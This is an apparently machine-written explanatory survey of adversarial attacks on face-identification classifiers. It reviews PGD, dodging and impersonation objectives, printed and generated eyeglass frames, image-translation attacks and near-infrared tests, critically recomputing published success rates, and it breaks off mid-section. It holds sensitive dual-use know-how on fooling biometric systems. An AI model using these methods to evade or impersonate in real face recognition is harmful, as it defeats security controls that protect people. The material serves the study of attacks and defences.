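# Adversarial attacks on classifiers that identify faces

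## What does a face-identification classifier do, and when has an attack on it succeeded?

A face-identification classifier is a neural network that matches a photograph of a face to a person on a fixed list, which may hold ten names or several thousand. It outputs a score for each person and reports the person with the highest score. As with other image classifiers, an attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a human viewer sees the same face but the network names somebody else. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first demonstration on image classifiers, in 2013.

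Published success rates for adversarial attacks on face-identification classifiers range from zero to 100%. Some of that spread comes from real differences between networks, but a good deal of it comes from researchers' choices about the task, the changes allowed, the attacker's knowledge of the network, and what counted as a success.

### From photograph to name

Suppose a photograph shows Anna, one of ten people on a classifier's list. The system first detects her face and aligns it, then passes the result to the network that identifies her. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describes this order, and current systems still use it.

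The detector finds the face and draws a box around it. The Viola-Jones detector was the usual choice for years. It puts each window of the image through a series of increasingly complex tests and discards the window as soon as it fails one. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) names two neural networks, MTCNN and RetinaFace, as leading detectors now.

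Next, software aligns the picture. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates, scales and shifts the picture so that these landmarks fall in roughly the same place every time. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

The aligned picture then enters the network, commonly as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Successive layers condense these into a much shorter list of features, the embedding, which should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues built two identity classifiers this way. They took the first 37 layers of the 39-layer face network from *Deep Face Recognition* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2015), kept those layers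 fixed as a feature extractor, and trained only a new final stage on about 40 images per person. On images held back from training, the classifier covering 10 people named the right person 97.43% of the time, and the one covering 143 people did so 96.75% of the time.

The final stage turns features into names. In the standard design it computes a score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ people on the list, and a softmax layer converts the $K$ scores into $K$ probabilities:

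$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Suppose Anna's photograph scores 5.19 for Anna, 2.48 for a colleague called Beth, and 0 for each of the other eight people. The exponentials are about 180 for Anna, 12 for Beth and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 200. Dividing by 200 gives Anna a probability of 0.90, Beth 0.06 and the others 0.005 each, so the classifier reports Anna.

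The word "probability" promises more than the formula delivers. Softmax only weighs the names on the list against one another: adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The list has no entry for "somebody else", so a photograph of a stranger also yields ten numbers that sum to 1. The values depend on the length of the list as well. With the same two scores for Anna and Beth and 2,620 other people at 0, Anna would still come first, but with a probability of about 0.06. (A network trained on 2,622 people learns wider gaps between scores, so the real effect is milder than this arithmetic.)

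### Closed sets, open sets and pairs

"Face recognition" covers several tasks. Huang and colleagues list three: deciding whether two pictures show the same person, whether a picture shows one particular individual, and which person from a set, if any, a picture shows. Kilany and Mahfouz follow the current convention, in which verification is a one-to-one comparison of two pictures and identification is a one-to-many search for a name. Usage has changed over time, and Huang and colleagues call the search for a name "face verification," so an older paper may use that term for what a newer one calls identification.

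*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing how well face recognition systems withstand attack, separates closed-set from open-set systems. In a closed-set system, everyone to be recognised was in the training data. Identification is then ordinary classification, as with Anna, and for verification the system classifies both pictures and checks whether the names agree.

In the open-set case, the people who appear at test time are usually absent from the training data, so the network has no output for them. The system instead keeps a gallery of labelled faces and measures how close the embedding of a new picture is to each of theirs. For verification, it accepts a pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. For identification, it picks the closest face in the gallery. An operator can enrol a new person by adding one photograph to the gallery, whereas a closed-set classifier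 needs a new output and more training.

To fool a closed-set classifier, an attacker has to move a picture across a boundary between names that the network learned in training. In an open-set system, the attacker instead has to change the distance between two embeddings enough to cross a threshold that the operator chose.

### How large a change the attacker may make

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model err. If $x$ is the clean picture, written as a list of numbers, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the network receives $x + \delta$. An attack is only meaningful if $\delta$ is limited, since otherwise an attacker could paste in a photograph of Beth. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore begins by fixing a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations.

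Two measures of the size of a change to a picture are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the picture. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and a typical $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 steps, or about 3% of the range.

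But all 150,528 values may change at once. If each changes by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 12.2 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1, but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit by a factor of about 32. The $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore allows faint noise over the whole face but not a single bright dot, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 12.2 allows both. Neither norm measures what a person would notice, and Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of perceptual similarity to future work.

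Some attacks limit the area of the image they change instead of how much they change it. Sharif and colleagues confined their changes to printed eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours inside the frames vary freely. Success rates under the two kinds of limit cannot be compared directly, because a perturbation that is small by one measure can be very large by the other.

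Researchers can either set a limit on the perturbation and ask whether any perturbation within it causes an error, or look for the smallest perturbation that causes a given error. Vakhshiteh and colleagues write the second version as minimising $\|x' - x\|_2$ over all pictures $x'$ that receive a different label from $x$. The minimum is the distance from the picture to the nearest decision boundary, called its margin. If the margin is larger than the limit set in the first version, no allowed perturbation can change the name.

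### Projected gradient descent

Finding a harmful perturbation among so many possible ones is an optimisation problem, usually solved with the same tool that trains the network. Training needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is $-\log p_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right person. The loss for Anna's clean photograph is 0.11, and it would rise to 1.61 if her probability fell to 0.20. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

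The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x L$, gives for each colour value the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full permitted size $\varepsilon$ in that direction, for every value at once. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

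$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any picture outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For example, a colour value might start at 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again. To make the network identify the face as a chosen person, the attacker puts that person's label into the loss and takes steps that lower the loss instead of raising it.

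PGD became the standard measure of robustness because of an experiment on its reliability. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, using handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for each picture were similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They did not exclude rarer, more damaging perturbations that gradients fail to find, and they did not test faces. A successful PGD run proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed run does not rule one out, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under any allowed perturbation.

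### What the attacker knows

Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and the architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the network's outputs, or only a substitute for the network.

Substitutes work because perturbations made for one model often mislead another, an effect called transfer. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked remote classifiers using only the labels returned for inputs they submitted, without probabilities or access to the training data. They trained a substitute on the labels for a small set of inputs. They then generated more inputs in the directions where the substitute's output varied most, obtained labels for them, and trained again. Perturbations computed on the finished substitute made a classifier hosted by MetaMind err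 on 84.24% of attempts, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same figures for Amazon and Google with only 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer to the two models' similar decision boundaries and correlated gradients.

These experiments did not target face classifiers, and they counted any wrong label as success. They show that secrecy alone is a weak protection, but how weak it is for face classifiers has to be measured separately. The term "black-box" is also too imprecise, because it doesn't specify how much the attacker knows or can learn from queries. The commercial face service that Sharif and colleagues queried returned its three most probable names with confidence scores, which is far more information than a single label. Tong and colleagues allow their attacker no queries, and they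 distinguish an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the architecture from one who knows either of them.

### Dodging, impersonation and the acceptance threshold

Sharif and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. A dodging attack succeeds when the system gives any result other than the person's true identity. An impersonation attack succeeds when the system recognises the person as a specific other person the attacker has chosen. Researchers more broadly call these untargeted and targeted attacks, respectively, and Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". Vakhshiteh and colleagues point out that dodging is easier because the attacker has more outputs to choose from. If the classifier always reports its top name, every successful impersonation is also a successful dodge.

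That last relation changes once the operator adds an acceptance threshold, so that the system accepts the top name only if its probability exceeds a set value. If an attacker perturbs Anna's photograph with Beth as the target, Beth's score might become 4.03 and Anna's 2.77, while the others remain at 0. Softmax then gives Beth 0.70, Anna 0.20, and the remaining eight 0.0125 each. Without a threshold, the classifier reports Beth, and both the dodge and the impersonation succeed. With a threshold of 0.85, the system rejects the picture. The dodge still succeeds because the system has failed to recognise Anna, but the impersonation fails because it has not accepted anyone as Beth.

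| Top name and probability after the attack | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, 0.90 | none | none |
| Anna, 0.70 | none | dodging |
| Beth, 0.70 | dodging and impersonation | dodging |
| Beth, 0.90 | dodging and impersonation | dodging and impersonation |
| A third person, 0.90 | dodging | dodging |

For a given set of perturbed pictures, a threshold can therefore only lower the impersonation rate and only raise the dodging rate. In the second row, Anna still ranks first, so a researcher who counts wrong top names records a failed attack, while one who counts accepted identities records a success. The appropriate count depends on the use. Dodging gains an attacker nothing at a locked door, where a rejected person stays outside, but in a search for a wanted person, the attacker wants to be rejected.

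A threshold makes a classifier reject some genuine photographs even when nobody attacks. On the ten-person classifier of Sharif and colleagues, a threshold of 0.85 reduced false acceptances (cases where the system accepts a person under the wrong name) to zero and left true acceptances at 92.31%. The system therefore failed to accept nearly 8% of unaltered photographs, and a dodging rate measured under that threshold includes such failures. For the 143-person classifier they chose 0.90, which gave 92.01% true and 0.4% false acceptances. Reducing false acceptances to zero there cut true acceptances to 41.42%, which they judged unusable. The 0.85 threshold also gave only partial protection, lowering the success of one eyeglass-frame impersonation from 88% to 75% of photographs.

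### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It means little without the goal, the perturbation limit, the attacker's knowledge and the threshold, and it also depends on which pictures are counted. Tong and colleagues define it as 1 minus accuracy. This simple definition also counts pictures that the network would have got wrong without an attack. If a classifier is 97.43% accurate on clean images, an attacker who does nothing has a success rate of 2.57%.

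Sample sizes are often small. Sharif and colleagues used 20 attackers with three pictures each in most of their digital experiments, which makes 60 attempts, so each attempt changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points. The closed-set tests by Tong and colleagues use 100 pictures, one per person. Differences of two or three points between results from samples this small are almost uninformative.

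Random guessing is another baseline. A classifier that picks one of $K$ names uniformly at random misnames a person with probability $(K-1)/K$ and picks any given target's name with probability $1/K$.

| People on the list | Random guess misnames the person | Random guess hits a chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 143 | 99.30% | 0.70% |
| 2,622 | 99.96% | 0.04% |

A dodging rate is better compared with the classifier's error rate on clean pictures than with the chance column. The trained classifiers make few errors on clean pictures, so a perfect dodging rate is a drastic result even though it is only ten percentage points above guessing with 10 people and 0.04 points above it with 2,622. The rise in the chance rate from 90% to 99.96% describes only guessing, so it doesn't show that longer lists make a trained network easier to attack.

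The chance column helps in judging impersonation. Two of the eyeglass-frame impersonations by Sharif and colleagues succeeded on about 16% of photographs, one against the ten-person classifier and one against the 143-person classifier. That is 1.6 times the chance rate for the first and about 23 times for the second. A stricter comparison for short lists assumes that the attacker only manages to dodge. If the ten-person classifier's mistakes are then spread evenly over the nine other people, 11% of the mistakes will land on the chosen target by accident. The 16% success rate against the ten-person classifier is therefore weak evidence that the attacker could steer the result at all.

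### The photographs behind the experiments

Four public collections of face photographs recur in this research, and they differ most in how many pictures they hold of each person.

- Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Huang and colleagues count 4,069 people who appear only once, which leaves nothing to test on after training, and they designed the collection for comparing pairs of strangers.
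- PubFig contains 58,797 images of 200 public figures, or nearly 300 each, according to Columbia University, which hosts it. It supplied 140 of the 143 people on the larger list that Sharif and colleagues trained.
- VGGFace, which Parkhi and colleagues assembled for their own network, contains 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, about 1,000 each.
- CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, roughly 20 each, and MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page adds that every image carries labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes.

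A dataset can include many people, or many pictures of each person, and still lack variety. Columbia University warns that LFW often contains several pictures of a person from the same event, in the same clothes and surroundings, and that algorithms can exploit this to get unrealistically high scores.

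## How do attacks change the identity a classifier reports, and how often do they work?

Much of the work on fooling identity classifiers builds on the eyeglass-frame attack that Sharif and colleagues published in 2016. They expressed dodging (being identified as anyone else) and impersonation (being identified as a chosen person) as optimisation problems, solved them on digital photographs, then printed the frames and wore them in front of a camera. Later researchers kept these two goals but changed the object, the camera or the attacker's access to the network.

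### The two objectives

Both problems use the familiar training loss, $L(\theta, x, c) = -\log p_c$, where $c$ can now be any person on the list. To impersonate a target $t$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the target's loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

To dodge, the attacker makes the loss for the true person $y$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

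On Anna's clean photograph, the classifier gives Beth a probability of 0.06, for a loss of 2.81. An impersonation that raises Beth's probability to 0.70 lowers her loss to 0.36. Dodging targets only Anna's probability, so the probability she loses can go to any of the other people or be split equally among them. If Anna's probability falls to 0.20 and the other nine people share the remaining 0.80 equally, each gets about 0.09. A classifier without a threshold still reports Anna, so the attacker has to push her probability lower.

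Sharif and colleagues used gradient descent to solve both problems and stopped after at most 300 steps, because further steps helped little. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had also penalized the size of the perturbation in their objective, to keep it invisible. Sharif and colleagues left out this penalty and, in most of their experiments, restricted the attack to the area of the frames.

### Attacks on digital photographs

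In the first round of experiments, the attacker could set every pixel value directly. Sharif and colleagues chose the targets at random from the classifier's list of people and tried each attack on three photographs of the same person.

| Area the attacker could change | Goal | People on the list | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | Dodging | 2,622 | 60 | 100% |
| Whole face | Impersonation | 2,622 | 60 | 100% |
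| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 10 | 30 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 143 | 60 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Dodging | 2,622 | 60 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 10 | 30 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 143 | 60 | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | Impersonation | 2,622 | 60 | 91.67% |

The only success rate below 100% reflects five failures in 60 attempts. Each pair of attacker and target had three photographs, so as few as two difficult pairs could account for all five failures. Sharif and colleagues suspect that, in the classifier that recognized the most people, regions assigned to other people lay between some attackers and their targets.

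When the attack could alter the whole face, it changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 colour steps, too little for anyone to see. Such small changes are also very fragile. When the researchers printed perturbations and scanned them back in, the colour values were off by an average of 22.9 steps per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the attack. A perfect success rate on digital images with the whole face altered therefore indicates very little about how well a person could fool the classifier in front of a camera.

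An attacker who can change an image's pixels can also target the face detector, which runs before the classifier. Sharif and colleagues perturbed 20 frontal photographs, and the Viola-Jones detector missed the face in 19 of them. The changes averaged 16 colour steps per pixel and were sometimes obvious. After they added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and glasses to the pictures, the detector missed all 20 faces with an average change of only 3 steps. They did not try this attack with real accessories, and neural networks have since largely replaced the Viola-Jones detector.

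### From pixels to a printed object

A physical attack loses strength between the computer and the camera. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, which covers 69 publications, separate two causes. Printers and cameras distort the colours, and the surroundings add shadows, changes of brightness, rotation and partial obstruction. Researchers mostly respond by building these losses into the objective. For a worn impersonation, Sharif and colleagues solved

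$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} L(\theta, x+\delta, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(\delta) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(\delta)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker and the two constants $\kappa$ set the weight of the added terms.

The formula sums over $X$ because no two photographs of a face have the same pixel values. A pattern fitted to one photograph may depend on a particular tilt of the head and fail on the next. It is more likely to work on a new photograph if it lowers the target's loss on a whole set of them. Sharif and colleagues also shifted and rotated the eyeglass frames slightly during the search, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time they are worn. The general form of this idea is to average the objective over many simulated views. Wang and colleagues list it as one of three widely used techniques, along with the two terms added in the formula.

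$TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth patterns. Cameras tend to blur abrupt changes between pixels, so an attack that relies on them disappears in the photograph. Smooth patterns also look more like ordinary glasses. $NPS$, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot produce. A screen shows far more colours than ink on paper, and the printer replaces the missing ones with others, which changes the perturbation in ways the attacker did not choose.

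All these terms make the original goal harder to achieve. The smoothest printable pattern is a plain frame, which does not fool the classifier, and the pattern with the lowest target loss is usually hard to print.

### Printed frames on three wearers

Three of the authors, Lujo Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif, wore the frames. Both the ten-person and the 143-person classifier had been trained to recognize their faces, so a misidentification could count as a successful dodge. Each wearer attempted one dodge and one impersonation against each classifier. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while it took 30 to 50 pictures per session. The patterns were computed from photographs taken in one session without frames, in which both classifiers identified all three people correctly.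 A printed frame cost about 22 US cents, and computing the patterns took up to four and a half hours on a laptop.

The results below give the share of pictures in which the attack succeeded. The threshold was 0.85 for the ten-person classifier and 0.90 for the 143-person classifier.

| Wearer | People on the list | Dodging | Target | Impersonation, no threshold | Impersonation, with threshold | Target's mean probability |
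|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| Sharif | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Sharif | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

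Dodging worked for everyone, and in five of the six cases the mean probability of the correct person fell to 0.03 or less. The exception was Sharif against the ten-person classifier, where the mean probability of his own name was still 0.35. He was the only person on that list who wore glasses in the training pictures, and the researchers think the network had learned to associate glasses with him. None of his pictures fooled it with the standard frames, so the researchers used larger ones that covered 10% of the picture instead of 6%. His success rates of 80% for dodging and 16.13% for impersonating Clive Owen both come from the larger frames.

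Impersonation succeeded in at least 87% of pictures for four attacker-target pairs and in about one picture in six for the other two. Sharif and colleagues suggest that some targets are especially hard for some people to impersonate. They also point out that one success in six could be enough at an entrance that allows unlimited attempts. With the threshold in place, though, neither of the two weaker pairs succeeded in any picture, so extra attempts would probably not have helped much.

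For the strong pairs, the effect of the threshold depended on how the probabilities were spread. Jovovich and Sharif had similar mean probabilities as targets, 0.78 and 0.75, but the threshold lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points for Jovovich and only 13 for Sharif. This was because in many of Bauer's successful pictures, Jovovich's probability was the highest on the list but below 0.85. The two impersonations with a 100% success rate were unaffected. For Carson Daly, the paper's text gives a mean probability of 0.99, while its table gives 0.90. The higher value fits better, since every picture passed a threshold of 0.90. Averaged over the six pairs, impersonation succeeded in 68% of pictures without a threshold and 54% with one.

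These percentages rest on few pictures. A rate of 87.87% matches 29 pictures out of 33, and 16.13% matches 5 out of 31.

### Eyeglasses from a generator

The 2016 method optimised the frames for smoothness, but not for looking like glasses someone would buy. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, replaced the direct search for colours with a generator, a neural network that produces complete frame designs. They collected 8,340 pictures of real eyeglasses from the web and transferred their textures to one fixed shape. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell these real designs from generated ones. The generator was trained to produce designs that the discriminator would classify as real and that would make the face classifier err, while the face classifier stayed fixed.

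For the second test they used the probabilities directly instead of their logarithms. In a targeted attack the generator raises the target's probability minus the sum of all the others. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$p_t - \sum_{i \neq t} p_i = p_t - (1 - p_t) = 2p_t - 1$$

and the corresponding quantity for dodging is $1 - 2p_y$. The goals are the same as in 2016. The researchers chose this form because the generator learned faster with it.

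The researchers attacked four classifiers, using two designs that were each trained to recognize either 10 or 143 people. One design used the large VGG face network from the 2016 study, and the other used OpenFace, a compact network meant for phones. Digitally adding harmless generated glasses frames to photographs made the first version of the 143-person VGG classifier misname 26.87% of people. The researchers added pictures with such frames to the training data, which reduced the error to 5%. The OpenFace classifiers still misnamed 14% of people in the 10-person version and 22% in the 143-person version, so their dodging rates include that much error that any pair of glasses might have caused.

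In their digital tests, a dodge counted as a success only if the classifier gave the true person a probability below 0.01, and an impersonation only if it gave the target a probability above 0.92. For comparison, they ran the 2016 method and a version of projected gradient descent, both confined to the frames. The gradient descent version could change each colour value by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

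| Classifier | Dodging, generator | Dodging, colour limit 0.12 | Impersonation, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, colour limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 37% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| VGG, 143 people | 100% | 53% | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 100% | 85% | 90% | 88% | 11% |

A limit of 31 steps is nearly four times the usual 8/255, and it still stopped most impersonations, since it applied to a small part of the picture. When the researchers raised it to 0.47, or about 120 steps, dodging returned to 100% and impersonation to between 78% and 100%. Eyeglass attacks evidently need large colour changes to make up for the small area. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the tightly limited attack ran for 100 steps and the others for up to 300.)

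The researchers also trained a detector to recognise attacked pictures, and it made no mistakes on 20 people it had not seen before. But it gave almost no protection against a generator trained to fool both the detector and the VGG classifiers. This generator's glasses looked less natural, but they dodged recognition in every attempt. They also achieved impersonation in 100% of attempts against the 10-person classifier and 90% against the 143-person one.

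#### The generated glasses in front of a camera

The same three people wore the new glasses, now with 3D-printed rims, and recorded a video of each attack with about 75 usable video frames. Dodging succeeded in 81% to 100% of the video frames, with a mean of 97%. Impersonation succeeded in 3% to 100%. Sharif and colleagues report a mean of 70% for impersonation, but the twelve individual results average 68%.

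The mean of about 70% leaves out the targets the researchers gave up on. When an impersonation failed, mostly because the design contained colours too extreme to print, they drew another target at random. They went through 22 targets to obtain the 12 results. Counting the ten abandoned targets as 0% lowers the mean to about 37%. The figure for a randomly chosen target is probably nearer to 37% than to 70%, although some of the abandoned attempts may have fooled the classifier in a few frames.

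Acceptance thresholds again affected some attacks more than others. When Bauer impersonated Milla Jovovich, the ten-person VGG classifier identified Bauer as Jovovich in 88% of frames, the same share as in 2016, but this time no frames passed the threshold, which was now 0.92. Across all twelve impersonations, an average of 37% of frames passed the threshold that applied, and in eight of the twelve, more than a fifth did.

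The researchers also tested their 2016 method on the new classifiers. It dodged in 67% of frames and impersonated in 31%. Nearly all of the loss in dodging came from Sharif. Bauer and Bhagavatula still dodged in 82% to 100% of frames, but Sharif never dodged three of the four classifiers and dodged the fourth in 36% of frames. In 2016 he had dodged the 143-person classifier in every picture. The difference is probably because the new classifiers were trained on many pictures with glasses, which suggests that the high rates of 2016 depended partly on networks trained on few such pictures. For impersonation, the comparison between the two methods is biased toward the generator, because it used targets for which the generator had already succeeded.

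Light and head pose also affected success rates. In a second set of recordings, the researchers used a lamp to vary the light from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%, but only after the researchers had modelled how the printed colours change with the light. Without that model, Sharif's average dodging rate over the four classifiers fell from 88% to 40%. In a statistical analysis of the physical tests, each extra degree the head turned up, down or sideways lowered the odds of success against the VGG classifiers by about 6%, so ten degrees nearly halved them.

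### Changing hair, make-up and glasses by image translation

Some attackers do not try to keep the change small. Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, trained a network that redraws a photograph so that the person has different hair colour, heavy make-up or eyeglasses, and at the same time looks like somebody else to the classifier. A viewer notices the new hair but should still recognise the person. The redrawing network is based on StarGAN, an image translation system. Its training objective rewards realistic pictures, the requested change of appearance, and the ability to recover the original photograph from the new one. Kakizaki and Yoshida added a fourth term for the attack:

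$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; \kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the highest score of anyone except the target, minus the target's score. With Beth as the target, it is 5.19 − 2.48 = 2.71 on Anna's clean photograph and 2.77 − 4.03 = −1.26 on the attacked picture from the threshold example. Training lowers this value, but only down to the floor $\kappa$, which Kakizaki and Yoshida set to −0.3, so increasing Beth's lead beyond 0.3 has no further benefit in training. A lead of 0.3 gives the target a probability of at most 57%, so an attack that just reaches the floor would fail against a threshold like the ones Sharif and colleagues used. Kakizaki and Yoshida, however, counted an attack as successful whenever the target had the highest score.

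Kakizaki and Yoshida built classifiers for 10 and 100 people chosen at random from CelebA, with 20 training pictures of each person. They built one pair on VGG16 and the other on ResNet50, two widely used image networks pretrained on faces. When the attacker had access to the weights, about 90% of attacks succeeded on average. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 65% to 100% with 10 people and from 50% to 99% with 100 people. All ten people served as targets in the 10-person case, but only five did in the 100-person case. Kakizaki and Yoshida also gave the attack term more weight and trained for longer in the 100-person case, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the number of people.

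Redrawing a picture causes some errors even without an attack. When Kakizaki and Yoshida switched off the attack term and changed only the appearance, accuracy with 10 people fell from 97% to 85% for VGG16 and from 100% to 93% for ResNet50. With 100 people, it fell from 95% to 73% for VGG16 and from 96% to 75% for ResNet50. They take these figures as a sign that the classifiers cope well with such changes, which seems generous given that about a quarter of the redrawn pictures were misidentified with 100 people. These errors cannot explain the impersonation rates, because accidental mistakes would rarely all result in the same chosen identity.

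To test whether the person remained recognisable, paid online workers compared 100 pairs of original and altered pictures, with five workers to a pair. In 76.6% of these judgements, the worker said that both pictures showed the same person. The workers apparently saw no pairs of unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how much of the other 23.4% was due to the attack and how much to ordinary human error.

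Kakizaki and Yoshida also argue that their changes are too large for certified defences, which guarantee the same answer for every picture within a certain $\ell_2$ distance of the original. On the ten-person classifiers, every guaranteed distance was below 630, on a colour scale of 0 to 255. They report average changes of roughly 15,000 for hair colour, 3.6 million for glasses and 461 million for make-up. The last two cannot be $\ell_2$ distances, because two pictures of this size can differ by at most about 99,000. If all three numbers are squared distances, the typical hair colour change is only about 121 and could fall within some of the guaranteed distances. The argument would still hold for glasses and make-up.

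### Near-infrared cameras

Many face recognition systems for access control use near-infrared cameras, which supply their own light and work in the dark. Their images vary less with the surroundings and have one brightness channel instead of three colour channels, which might make these systems harder to attack. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this idea with printed greyscale eyeglasses.

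Their systems have no softmax layer. They match an infrared picture, by cosine similarity, against a gallery with one ordinary photograph per person. Without a threshold, such a system always names somebody from a fixed list, so dodging and impersonation work as they do for a classifier. If $f$ computes the embedding and $g_c$ is the stored embedding of person $c$, the dodging attack maximises

$$\max_{c \neq y} \cos\left(f(x+\delta), g_c\right) - \cos\left(f(x+\delta), g_y\right)$$

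which is the lead of the closest wrong person over the right one. The dodge succeeds as soon as this value is positive.

Cohen and Sharif compared six objectives for impersonation on the same model. The simplest, which only increased similarity to the target, succeeded in 84.37% of digital attempts. The best, which also reduced similarity to every other person who scored close to the target, succeeded in 91.01%, and the weakest in 72.07%. The best and weakest objectives differed by 19 points, so a low success rate can result from a poor choice of objective rather than a robust network.

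The experiment used six models. Four are versions of LightCNN, a compact face network, further trained on infrared pictures: one with all 361 people in the gallery, one with 100, one with 10, and one defended by also training on pictures with adversarial rectangular patches. The other two are the original LightCNN and ResNeSt, a larger network for ordinary colour pictures. Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and each attack was scored on ten pictures.

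| Model | Digital dodging | Digital impersonation | Worn dodging | Worn impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, original | 100% | 90.92% | 93.33% | 100% |
| LightCNN, infrared training, all people | 100% | 91.01% | 100% | 96.66% |
| LightCNN, infrared training, 100 people | 100% | 94.95% | 100% | 66.66% |
| LightCNN, infrared training, 10 people | 100% | 98.78% | 100% | 76.66% |
| LightCNN, defended | 100% | 52.66% | 96.66% | 36.66% |
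| ResNeSt | 100% | 89.05% | 100% | 90.00% |

Across all six models, the worn glasses had a mean success rate of 98.33% for dodging and 77.77% for impersonation. Excluding the defended model raises the impersonation mean to 86% and barely changes the dodging mean. Using infrared images evidently did not by itself protect the models.

The defence did nothing useful against dodging, but it more than halved the success rate of impersonation by people wearing the attack. The remaining 36.66% success rate is an average of very different results. One wearer impersonated the assigned target in all ten pictures, another in one and the third in none. The defence's effectiveness apparently depends a great deal on who attacks and whom they try to imitate.

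### Attackers without the network's weights

The results so far assume an attacker who can read the network's weights. Operators of face recognition services rarely publish them, so Sharif and colleagues also ran a small test on Face++, a commercial service, in 2016. They had it learn the same ten people as their smaller classifier. The attack tried out 25 pairs of digitally drawn glasses at a time and moved the whole group towards the designs that scored best, a search method called particle swarm optimisation. The score, computed from the three names and confidence values in each answer, was

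$$\text{rank of the target} \times \frac{\text{confidence of the top name}}{\text{confidence of the target}}$$

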